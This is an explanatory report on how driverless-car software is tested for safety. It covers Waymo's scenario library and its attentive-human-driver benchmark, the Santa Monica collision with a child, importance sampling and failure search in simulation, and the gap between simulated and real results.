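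An alternative is adaptive sampling, in which a program finds scenes the software handles badly and creates more like them. This is better for finding unknown weaknesses, but each release would then be tested on different scenes, and engineers could not tell whether it was better than the last one. Waymo keeps the library fixed to compare releases and looks for unknown weaknesses in other ways, including simulated deployments.

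### How fast the model driver reacts

Under ISO 34502, a developer can define "safe enough" in two ways. The first is a limit on how often something dangerous may happen, such as once in a given number of driving hours. The second is a reference driver, whose abilities determine which crashes the car should be able to prevent. A limit on frequency makes sense for a whole fleet, but the average can be good even if the software handles one type of crash badly, whereas a reference driver lets engineers judge individual scenes.

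Waymo says it combines the two approaches, because it compares its software with a reference driver and adds up the results over groups of scenes. Its method is still mostly the second approach, since it does not weight the scenes by how often they occur.

Waymo's reference driver is NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It models a driver who is sober, awake and looking at the hazard when it appears. Kusano and colleagues point out that no real person drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

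The model driver needs a reaction time, and researchers traditionally used a fixed figure, such as 1.25 seconds to respond to the brake lights of the car in front. Real drivers' response times vary widely. In four simulator experiments on braking behind another car, the averages ranged from about 1 second to more than 3, largely because some experiments used more urgent situations than others.

Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, tie the response to surprise instead. A driver expects the car ahead to carry on, sees evidence that it is not doing so, and acts once the evidence is strong enough. The faster the evidence builds up, the sooner the driver responds. The researchers measure this with two moments:

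- The first surprising sign, for example brake lights on a freeway with no traffic ahead.
- The point at which the danger is plain. For a car in front, they chose the moment when its image in the driver's eye is growing by 0.05 radians per second. A car 1.8 metres wide and 15 metres ahead grows at this rate when the gap is closing at about 6 metres per second.

The time between the two is the ramp-up time. Fitting a straight line to recorded conflicts gave:

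response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The model driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once (a ramp-up time of zero), and about 1.6 seconds after the first sign if the danger takes two seconds to become obvious. The old figure of 1.25 seconds would make the model driver too quick in emergencies that develop slowly and too slow in sudden ones, where a self-driving car could then beat it too easily.

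The line rests on modest evidence from 36 rear-end crashes and near misses in SHRP 2, after the researchers removed drivers who were drowsy or looking elsewhere. None involved a pedestrian in the driver's path. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so the line accounts for about 30% of the variation in these drivers' response times. People marked the key moments by watching video, and when two of them disagreed by 0.3 seconds or more, they settled it by discussion.

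Waymo can make the test harder or easier by changing the first number in the formula. Lowering it is roughly like choosing a quicker driver from the human population. Waymo sets a stricter test for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles by using a lower number. Kusano and colleagues do not give either number, so an outsider cannot tell whether the software has to match an average attentive driver or an unusually quick one.

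### What the model driver does next

After it reacts, the model driver attempts each scene three times, once only braking, once swerving left, and once swerving right. Waymo keeps the best outcome, whereas a human driver has to choose one response without knowing how it will turn out.

Waymo's rule makes the model driver a demanding benchmark in some conflicts. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) reviews a simulator experiment in which an oncoming vehicle cut across the driver's lane. About a third of the participants braked and swerved left, behind the other vehicle, and all of them avoided a collision. Most of the rest braked in their lane or steered right, and typically crashed. Under Waymo's rule, the model driver would get credit for the left swerve every time it worked.

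Johnson and colleagues at Waymo and the University of Leeds ran their own experiment with three versions of a similar conflict. Participants reliably took a clear way out when the oncoming car left one, but when its path was uncertain they were less decisive and usually crashed. The researchers warn against calling such drivers careless, because the correct manoeuvre is often obvious only afterwards.

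Waiting can also be the better choice. In the experiment that Johnson and colleagues review, drivers who escaped to the left began steering after 3.4 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for those who steered right. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which drivers facing an oncoming car notice it, wait to see what it will do, and then respond. A general assumption about reaction times does not fit these drivers, and a model that uses a single response-time formula followed by a single manoeuvre leaves out the waiting. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* presents a newer kind of model that handles the choice of manoeuvre, its timing and its execution together.

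But when a pedestrian appears a few metres ahead of a slow car, braking is usually the obvious response. The three attempts then give the model driver little advantage, and the outcome depends almost entirely on its reaction time.

Regulators also use such models. United Nations rules on automated driving require performance at least as good as that of a "competent and careful" human driver, and provide two driver models to determine which crashes such a driver could have prevented. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) is an outside assessment of how well those models fit that description. NIEON needs similar outside scrutiny, especially because all four people who wrote the response-time paper worked at Waymo.

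### The pass rule

Waymo sorts its scenes into safety groups by the type of conflict and who else is involved. One group covers vehicles that cut across the car's path from the side, and includes left turns, right turns and vehicles going straight. There are also two large groups, one for all conflicts with vehicles and one for all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model driver.

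For the second count, Waymo estimates how likely each impact is to cause an injury of level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to grade injuries. Level 3 is "serious". An impact counts as a serious-injury event if the probability reaches a threshold:

| Who is at risk | Probability of serious injury that counts |
|---|---|
| People in a collision between vehicles | 5% |
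| Child pedestrian | 1.5% |
| Other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | 10% |

The threshold for children is low because the formula for pedestrian injuries ignores age, and a car is likely to strike more of a small child's body with its lower front. The 10% threshold matches a severity level in ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars. Under it, an impact with an 8% chance of seriously injuring an adult cyclist counts as a collision but not as a serious-injury event, and an impact with an 11% chance counts the same as one with a 60% chance. The same thresholds apply to the model driver, so they do not obviously favour Waymo, but they make the comparison less precise than the injury estimates it is based on.

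Grouping prevents Waymo from offsetting poor results with pedestrians by doing well with trucks, but good results can still offset poor ones within a group. For example, software that did worse than the model driver in left-turn conflicts could pass if it did well enough when other vehicles went straight. Kusano and colleagues say that beating the model in every scene is not practical, partly because the model gets three attempts.

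A scene adds nothing to the comparison if the emergency is so easy that everyone avoids it or so sudden that nobody can, because the software and the model driver will normally get the same result. Waymo therefore runs faster and slower versions of the model driver through each group of scenes. If the difference in their failure rates is not statistically significant, engineers add more scenes. They do this check without looking at the software's results, which is a sensible precaution against choosing scenes that suit the software.

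The library contains relatively few easy scenes, so testing with it could miss a strange software fault that causes a crash in one of them. Waymo relies on its other methods to find such faults.

### San Francisco and Phoenix

Kusano and colleagues illustrate the method with Waymo's move from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, into San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The new service had a maximum speed limit of 30 miles per hour instead of 45 and no roundabouts, so engineers could drop some scenes. But Waymo's data showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in Chandler. Its cars were 50 times as likely to meet more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds in San Francisco, and people on scooters or skateboards passed close by at speed 17 times as often as in Chandler.

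The engineers added scenes to match, including a pedestrian who breaks away from a crowd and a scooter rider who starts along a crosswalk and suddenly leaves it. The two cities also have 34% more street parking than the Chandler area and more double-parked vehicles. The library already had pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, and Waymo added pedestrians stepping out from behind vehicles stopped in a traffic lane, including one who jumps off the back of a delivery truck.

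The finished test had more than 13,000 scenes in 35 safety groups, an average of about 370 per group. Pedestrians and cyclists featured in 48% of the scenes. Waymo reports that the software met the criterion for both collisions and serious injuries in every group. It does not report the scores, so the public cannot tell by what margin the software passed.

Waymo also checked the library against its test drives in the new area. Engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the Waymo car was the responder, all from occasions when an operator had taken over. The library had no suitable scene for 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of these, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not anticipated.

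Kusano and colleagues conclude that the library already covered most of what the cars met, and that the missing quarter shows why the check is necessary. Both conclusions are fair. A quarter is a large share for a library that Waymo had developed over about six years, and the company added the missing scenes only because operators were in the cars to prevent the real collisions. They also claim that this process converges on a representative set of scenes. To support that, Waymo would need to repeat the check on later drives and show that the missing share falls, but the paper reports only one round.

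### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has also compared its software with human drivers in simulations of real crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed how the vehicles moved in the fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017, then replaced a human driver with Waymo's software (*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*). There were 72 crashes, according to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021). Many involved two vehicles, so the researchers put the software in each driver's place in turn. This gave 91 simulations, 52 with Waymo as the initiator and 39 with Waymo as the responder.

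The software avoided all 52 crashes that the human initiator had caused. Someone who causes a fatal crash has often run a red light or left their lane, and police had reported many of the drivers in these crashes as impaired. Software that obeys the rules does not start such a crash. Avoiding these crashes would save lives on a real road, but it provides little evidence about how the car handles an emergency.

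As the responder, the software avoided 32 of the 39 crashes (82%). Waymo says the software made the others less severe, except those in which another vehicle rear-ended its car.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, then compared the software with the model driver in the 16 responder cases in which the Waymo car had needed to take urgent action and had not been struck from behind. The software prevented 12 of these crashes and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, while the model prevented 10 and removed 84%. The researchers add that the software did better than the model on injury risk in every event. This comparison must rest on the six cases in which the model crashed, because the model left no injury risk to reduce in the other ten.

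A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, and both results come from Waymo's simulator with artificial sensor data. The study is reasonable evidence that a sober driver who is looking at the road could prevent most fatal crashes of this kind, and that Waymo's software was at least comparable, but it is much weaker evidence of how far ahead the software might be. SAE International published the paper in April 2026 with the same results (Scanlon and colleagues, 2026), so the recent date does not mean that Waymo has tested its current software this way.

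Together, the two studies also show that the software avoided 32 crashes as the responder, 12 by urgent braking or swerving and 20 by driving in a way that kept the emergency from arising. Scanlon and colleagues call the latter conflict avoidance. Their examples include keeping a safe distance, obeying the speed limit and taking care where something blocks the view.

NIEON cannot measure that skill because the model driver copies everything the Waymo car does, including its speed, and takes over only when the emergency begins. Scanlon and colleagues chose this design so that they could study the reaction on its own.

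Kusano and colleagues compared two releases. The older one tended to brake lightly and pass close to a crossing pedestrian. The newer one was more cautious, braking earlier and harder, yet it had more simulated collisions. Its score against the model driver hardly changed, because the new behaviour also altered when the model driver began to react. The score therefore could not reflect the new release's added caution, and it would be equally unable to reflect a lack of care before emergencies in another release.

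### The Santa Monica collision

This limitation became important on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

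At about 8:30 in the morning, the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove north with nobody inside. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and quickly crossed the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked and struck her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

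In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before hitting her. It said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. An academic journal published the response-time model in 2024, but the paper's data came from rear-end conflicts. Waymo has not published its calculation for this collision, including how far away the girl was when she became visible and what reaction time it assumed for the human driver.

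An invented example shows how the two speeds could arise. A car is travelling at 7.6 metres per second, which is 17 miles per hour, when a pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead. After a response time t, it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It has covered 7.6t metres by then and has 8 − 7.6t metres left in which to slow down, so its speed at impact is:

v = √(7.6² − 2 × 7 × (8 − 7.6t))

With a response time of 0.58 seconds, the car has 3.6 metres left for braking and hits the pedestrian at about 6 miles per hour. With 0.9 seconds, it has less than 1.2 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 14 miles per hour. Waymo's claim is physically plausible but very sensitive to the response time. The people who marked the videos for the response-time model could disagree by almost a third of a second, nearly the gap between these two cases, before they had to discuss it.

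Waymo's library had contained scenes of this general kind since at least 2022. Under the pass rule, the Santa Monica collision would not have been a failure, because the car and the model driver would each have had one collision and the car's was at a lower speed. The test measures whether the software does at least as well as the model from the moment the child appears.

### Should the car have been going slower?

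A careful driver who saw a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time might have expected a child to get out of one and slowed down. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January, and in its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children. The agency also planned to examine how the cars are meant to behave near schools and whether they keep to posted speed limits.

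The invented example shows how much the earlier speed could matter. In the next table, only the speed and the response time change, while the 8 metres and the braking force stay the same.

| Speed before braking | Response in 0.58 seconds | Response in 0.9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.9 metres short | Hits at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops 2.2 metres short | Stops 0.4 metres short |

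At 13 miles per hour, even the slower-reacting driver stops in time, so in this example driving 4 miles per hour slower helps more than reacting a third of a second faster. Waymo's comparison leaves out the possibility of a slower approach, because its model driver also arrives at 17 miles per hour. The figure of 14 is for an attentive person who suddenly takes over Waymo's car, whereas a careful person might have been driving slower than 17 to begin with.

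Waymo's public reply is its original statement, in which it stressed that the girl appeared suddenly and that the car detected her immediately, braked hard and hit her at a lower speed than the model driver would have. These points concern what happened once she stepped out. Waymo did not explain in the statement why the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour, or whether the school and the line of cars had affected its speed.

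The car's speed can be defended to some extent. It was well below the limit of 25 miles per hour where it hit the girl. Drivers pass lines of stopped cars every day, and if they slowed to walking pace each time, traffic would barely move. Johnson and colleagues also warn about the bias of deciding after a collision that someone should have seen it coming.

But the cues were there before the girl appeared. The collision happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's speed inside that zone. NHTSA's opening document described the vehicle that hid the girl as a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, using video from the school and the car, describes a queue at a stop sign. A queue of cars beside a school at that hour is a good reason to expect children to get out.

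The objection is therefore a strong criticism of Waymo's comparison, but it does not yet establish that the car drove carelessly. To settle that, investigators need to know how fast careful drivers pass that school at drop-off time and what the software was designed to do there. Waymo could publish the speeds its cars have recorded from other drivers on such streets and its own rules for driving on them.

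School district officials in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo to take a simpler precaution and not offer rides while pupils are arriving and leaving, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. They were complaining about cars passing stopped school buses, but the same restriction would have kept the car away from the Santa Monica school that morning.

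The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. In November NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which concerns school buses and is separate from the Santa Monica case (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

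## Estimating how often rare crashes would happen

A scenario library does not give a crash rate, because engineers do not weight its scenes by how often they occur on the road. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in simulation. When a person crossed the street away from a crosswalk, the simulated car hit them in 79% of runs. The car would not necessarily hit the same share of jaywalkers in a real city, because the researchers left out the easiest crossings and tested the hardest ones most densely.

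Engineers can get the missing frequencies from recorded driving, or they can build a statistical model of traffic that supplies them.

### Simulated deployments

A simulated deployment uses recorded driving, so common situations appear in it more often than rare ones. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* described two versions in 2020. In one, engineers run new software against whole recorded drives. A single developer can start this test and cover a huge distance quickly, but the results depend entirely on the simulator's accuracy. In the other, the software drives a real car with a trained operator aboard, and engineers simulate only what would have happened after the operator took over. This version is more credible because the software did nearly all of the driving on a real road, but it is much slower because a new release needs new road miles.

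Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, published results from the second version. They cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, almost all driven in 2019 with an operator aboard. Waymo re-ran each takeover in up to three steps:

1. The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration at the takeover, and runs the software version that was driving at the time.
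2. A program checks whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, the simulator replaces that person's recorded movement with a modelled reaction, such as braking after a delay, and the program checks again.

The third step prevents some of the false collisions that log replay produces. For these results, though, Waymo used models that always react the same way to the same situation. Real people's reactions vary, and Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, while some simulations that ended without a collision could have ended in one if another driver had been distracted. The engineers also sometimes had to judge a driver's condition. In one case, a car came towards the Waymo in the wrong lane late at night. The engineers assumed its driver was impaired or exhausted and would not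 react, so in the simulation the car hit the stopped Waymo at 29 miles per hour.

Waymo counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. It graded each one on the ISO 26262 severity scale, using the impact speed, the angle and what the car hit or was hit by. The scale runs from S0, where no injury is expected, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 begins at a 10% chance of at least a minor injury.

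| Severity | Actual outcome | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 |

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the re-run. The few that did still matter a great deal, because 13 of the 17 S1 events are simulated outcomes. Had Waymo counted only what happened on the road, the operators' good driving would have made the software look much safer than it was. (Two of the simulated outcomes were real contacts that would have been worse if the operator had not taken over.)

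The 47 events come to about one contact per 130,000 miles, which is frequent enough to track minor collisions. But Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw meaningful conclusions about S2 and S3 events. None were observed, so the rule of three used in the road-mileage calculation gives only a 95% upper limit of about one per 2 million miles.

Waymo also uses simulated deployments to track how often the car fails to finish a trip and whether it obeys traffic rules. Unfinished trips and rule violations are common enough to measure this way, but severe crashes are too rare, because recorded driving contains only the dangers the fleet happened to meet. The Phoenix data contain one head-on collision, the simulated one with the wrong-way driver, and replaying the same miles would not add another wrong-way driver.

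### Importance sampling

A statistical model of traffic can produce as many wrong-way drivers as engineers want, but a realistic model produces them as rarely as real traffic does.

Let x stand for one simulated drive, including where everyone starts and what the other road users do. Let p(x) be the probability of that drive in normal traffic. In plain sampling, engineers draw n drives from p and count the crashes. If the true crash probability is P, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its random error), as a fraction of P, is:

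√((1 − P) / (nP))

Estimating a crash probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million simulation runs, of which about 100 end in a crash. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash at any single time step between one in a million and one in a billion, and concludes that even extremely large datasets give noisy estimates.

Importance sampling draws the drives from a harsher distribution, q, in which dangerous behaviour is more common, and corrects for this afterwards:

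estimated crash probability = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here I(x) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the drive's weight. If a drive is a thousand times as likely in the harsher traffic as in normal traffic, a crash in that drive counts as one thousandth of a crash.

Suppose one run in ten drawn from q ends in a crash, and every crash has the same weight. That weight must be one in 100,000 for the estimated crash rate to be one in a million. Engineers then only need to estimate the share of runs that crash, which has a relative standard error of √(0.9 / (0.1n)) after n runs. This reaches 10% at 900 runs, about 90 of which crash. Both methods therefore need roughly the same number of crashes, but importance sampling needs only about 1/110,000 as many runs. Equal weights are an ideal case, and the more the weights vary, the more runs engineers need.

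In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how they build q. At each time step, a program takes every manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle and multiplies how often human drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash with the car under test. It then adds up the results for each vehicle. The simulator makes the vehicle with the highest total drive more dangerously, while the others drive normally.

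For example, a driver might cut in sharply once in 10,000 such moments, and the simulator might raise this to one in ten. A run in which the driver cuts in then gets a weight of 1/1,000. If the driver stays in lane, the weight is 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. Weights multiply over a drive, so two cut-ins in a row would give a weight of 1/1,000,000.

### When the traffic model is wrong

The correction works only if p is right. If half of a release's crashes involve another driver running a red light, and drivers in the model run red lights half as often as real drivers, the estimate will be 25% too low however many runs engineers add. The standard error will not reflect this bias.

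A model that reproduces ordinary driving well can still get the frequency of crashes wrong, because recordings of ordinary driving contain so few crashes. Liu and colleagues therefore simulate human error by giving each driver a small chance, at every step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust how often different errors occur, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of crashes resembles the official statistics.

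In the finished model, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The match is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics, which partly explains it. The comparison also covers only how people crash into each other, and they may behave differently around a driverless car that, for example, brakes earlier than they expect.

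Estimates can also be wrong if simulated drivers react unrealistically in the last second before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations often leave out drivers' emergency responses, which makes the collisions too aggressive. If simulated drivers never brake or swerve at the last moment, some near misses will become crashes, and the estimated crash rate will be too high. The paper's system, CrashSim, finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users.

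Even with a perfect p, the estimate can fail if q misses a way of crashing. Suppose a car's one-in-a-million crash probability is split equally between collisions with vehicles that cut in and collisions caused by a fault at roundabouts. Engineers know about the first danger and make it common in q, but leave roundabouts unchanged. A test of a thousand runs will almost certainly contain no roundabout crash, so the estimate will be about half the true value, with a misleadingly small standard error. About one in 2,000 such tests will contain a roundabout crash. Because the crash is no more common under q, its weight will be about 1, and the estimate will jump to one in a thousand, a thousand times too high.

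This could easily happen with driverless cars. Liu and colleagues treat the car as a black box, so they estimate how dangerous a manoeuvre is by putting a model of a human driver in its place. If that model would cope easily, the simulator may leave the traffic unchanged. But software sometimes fails where people do not, and such a failure would then be as rare in the test as on the road. The researchers keep some natural behaviour in the harsher traffic to limit the effect of these mistakes. No manoeuvre becomes impossible, so the estimate is right in the long run, but for a fault like the one at roundabouts, getting an accurate estimate could again take 100 million drives or more.

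### What the method found in Autoware

Liu and colleagues ran Autoware through about 3,500 laps of a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has traffic lights, roundabouts and an urban main road. They estimated one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

*TeraSim*, an earlier paper from the same group (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), put Autoware at 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. Most of the difference between those two multiples comes from the human benchmark, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. The self-driving crash rate differed by less than 40%. A claim such as "1,000 times worse than a human" therefore depends heavily on which human crashes the researchers count.

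Autoware is also an easy case for this method because it crashes often. At one crash every 332 miles, plain sampling would produce a hundred crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. Software as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million miles to produce as many, and a company preparing to deploy would need importance sampling for software that safe. The researchers also gave Autoware the true position of everything around it, so their figure leaves out crashes caused by failing to detect something.

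The test was more informative about particular faults. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a certain position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car that was facing a red light, because its path-prediction software did not account for traffic lights. Someone writing a scenario library would probably not have thought of either situation.

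Some crashes require two unlikely events in a row. Sun and colleagues describe a vehicle cutting in front of the Autoware car, which braked to a stop. The other vehicle drove off, the Autoware car pulled away very slowly, and the driver behind ran into it. Waymo's collision avoidance tests would not have counted this crash, because they exclude impacts to the rear.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures rather than estimating their rate. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score. The program controls the disturbances in a scene, such as when a pedestrian steps out or how large a sensor error is. It scores high if the car crashes, and higher if the disturbances that led to the crash were likely.

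The score usually adds the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities. Suppose the car would crash if one driver made a mistake with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or if two drivers independently made mistakes with a probability of 1 in 100 each. The second route has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the search ranks the first higher. If the score ignored probability, the search might return a crash in which six drivers attack the car at once, which is too unlikely to be useful.

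This gives engineers a list of plausible crashes to fix but not a crash rate, which would require adding up the probabilities of all the ways a crash could happen, including those the search did not find.

In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues published a method in *Nature*, called dense reinforcement learning, that combines a learned search with importance weights so that it can also estimate a crash rate. The program learns when the vehicles around the car should do something dangerous. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly at this because almost every moment of traffic is uneventful, so the program learns very little from it. Feng's team removed the uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. They then tested the method with a real car surrounded by virtual traffic on city and highway test tracks in Michigan.

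Accounts of the speed-up differ. The headline of Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) claims a factor of 1,000, but the article reports that the method needs 99.99% fewer miles, a factor of 10,000. Sun and colleagues, who built the method into their simulator, give a range of 1,000 to 100,000. These figures measure how much sooner the method produces a result than naturalistic testing would, not whether the underlying traffic model is accurate.

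*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tries to keep the search realistic in crowded scenes. It argues that many search methods cope poorly when lots of road users move at once, and that engineers often have to choose a few quantities by hand for the program to vary. It also argues that rare-event methods such as importance sampling often assume overly simple traffic. Its own method searches over the complete paths of the road users and penalises traffic that departs too far from normal behaviour. A weak penalty allows unrealistic crashes, while a strong one may keep the search from finding any crashes.

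### Comparing one release with the next

Suppose engineers search for failures in an old release and find 100 scenes in which it crashes. They run the new release on the same scenes, and it crashes in 30. This does not show a 70% improvement in safety, because the engineers chose only scenes in which the old release crashed. A new release that was no safer overall would probably also crash in fewer than 100 of these scenes, because some of its crashes would happen in other scenes.

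Searching each release separately for failures does not show which release is worse. If a search finds 40 failures in one release and 60 in the next, the second may be worse, or its faults may be easier to find. Both counts also depend on how long the search runs. Sun and colleagues consider it an advantage that their simulator finds failures specific to each vehicle. This helps with debugging, but it does not make the counts comparable between releases.

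The engineers could search for failures in both releases and run each release on the scenes found for the other, which would at least remove the bias against the old one. Importance sampling gives a better comparison because they can test each release in its own harsher traffic, then use the weights to convert both results back to the same normal traffic. More runs make each estimate more precise, whereas more runs in a search mainly find more failures.

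Comparing two releases still takes more runs than estimating a single rate. With a standard error of 10% on each rate, the error on the difference is about 14%, so a real improvement of 20% could easily be mistaken for chance. In the ideal case above, 3,600 runs of each release would halve that error, which is a small number of runs by the standards of simulation.

A comparison between two software releases can be more reliable than either release's estimated crash rate. If every kind of dangerous behaviour is half as common in the simulation as on real roads, both estimated rates will be half what they should be, but their ratio will be correct. But if only red-light running is too rare, the comparison will understate the improvement in a release that has become better at avoiding red-light runners.

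## How closely simulation matches the road

A simulator can mislead engineers by making driving easier or harder than it is on the road. If driving is easier in the simulator, tests miss failures that will later happen in traffic. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call this false confidence. If driving is harder, tests produce false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator. False confidence is the greater danger in a release decision, but false alarms matter too, because fixing a fault that isn't real also changes how the car drives on real streets.

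Whether a simulator matches the road depends on four things:

- whether the simulated sensors mislead the software in the same way as real ones
- whether the simulated people behave like people
- whether the simulated car brakes, steers and accelerates like the real one
- whether engineers simulate the right situations at all

A simulator can match the road well in one respect and badly in another. Simulating a car's brakes exactly is little help if the simulated cameras make every pedestrian easy to see. Yet most research looks at one aspect at a time. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and only 61 reported more than one type of measurement, such as sensor accuracy together with vehicle motion or safety outcomes. They warn that reducing one discrepancy does not show that a test would have the same result on the road.

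### Waymo's checks on a test track

The most direct check is to run the same event in simulation and with a real car. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo did this before each start of driverless service. Its staff reproduced about 70 scenarios on a closed track, using the software release they were considering. A trained operator sat behind the wheel, but the software kept driving even if a collision was coming, so the only things the car could hit were soft targets such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins.

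Waymo required its simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests and, in most runs, to place the simulated car level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. A car that is further ahead usually has less room to stop, so both conditions favour a pessimistic simulator. This strengthens Waymo's case, because its software has to match the model driver even though the simulator slightly understates the software's performance.

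As Kusano and colleagues describe it, though, the first condition compares only totals, so a simulator that produced five collisions in the wrong five scenes would satisfy it. Seventy scenes is also a small sample. Even if Waymo had picked them at random from its library of 13,000, and simulation and track results had agreed every time, by the rule of three the two could still disagree in about 4% of the library, or more than 500 scenes.

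The comparison leaves out crashes between vehicles because Waymo cannot let its car hit another car on the track, although conflicts with vehicles make up about half the library. Mannequins cannot make decisions or react to the car as a person would, so the check provides no evidence about how other drivers behave. The check also cannot cover the scenes that Waymo built entirely in software. Waymo ran the check itself, and an outsider could not repeat it without access to the company's software and simulator.

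The simulator's results also vary between runs of the same release, usually by no more than 1.5% of a group's scenes for collisions and 0.6% for serious-injury events. In an average group of about 370 scenes, that is five or six collisions and two serious-injury events. A release passes only if it has no more collisions than the model driver, so one that is only two or three collisions under the limit could pass on one run and fail on the next.

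### An experiment with a model car

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) offer independent evidence on sensors and vehicle motion. They built a digital copy of a small model car and used two driving programs to drive both cars around matching indoor tracks with obstacles. One program used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The other found obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor and planned a path around them.

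The researchers also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved around the room but its software received simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality tests, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added.

Both programs completed an easy course every time in all four set-ups. The table shows how often they crashed or left the track in harder conditions.

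| Program and conditions | Real car | Simulation only | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera program, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor program, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera program, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

Simulation overstated the real car's failures in the first row and understated them in the other two. The samples are small, and if four failures fell at random among 16 runs, all four would occur in the real car's runs about 4% of the time. But simulation and reality disagreed widely in all three rows, and the mixed-reality tests matched the real failure count each time.

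To find the cause of the failures in the second row, the researchers gave the depth-sensor program the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures had come from sensing. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same commands, it travelled 30% farther, turned left with a 45% smaller radius, and stopped in a 12% shorter distance. These errors did not change the result on this course once the program knew where the obstacles were, but they could matter more at road speeds. A car braking from 30 miles per hour at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop, so a 12% error is about 1.5 metres.

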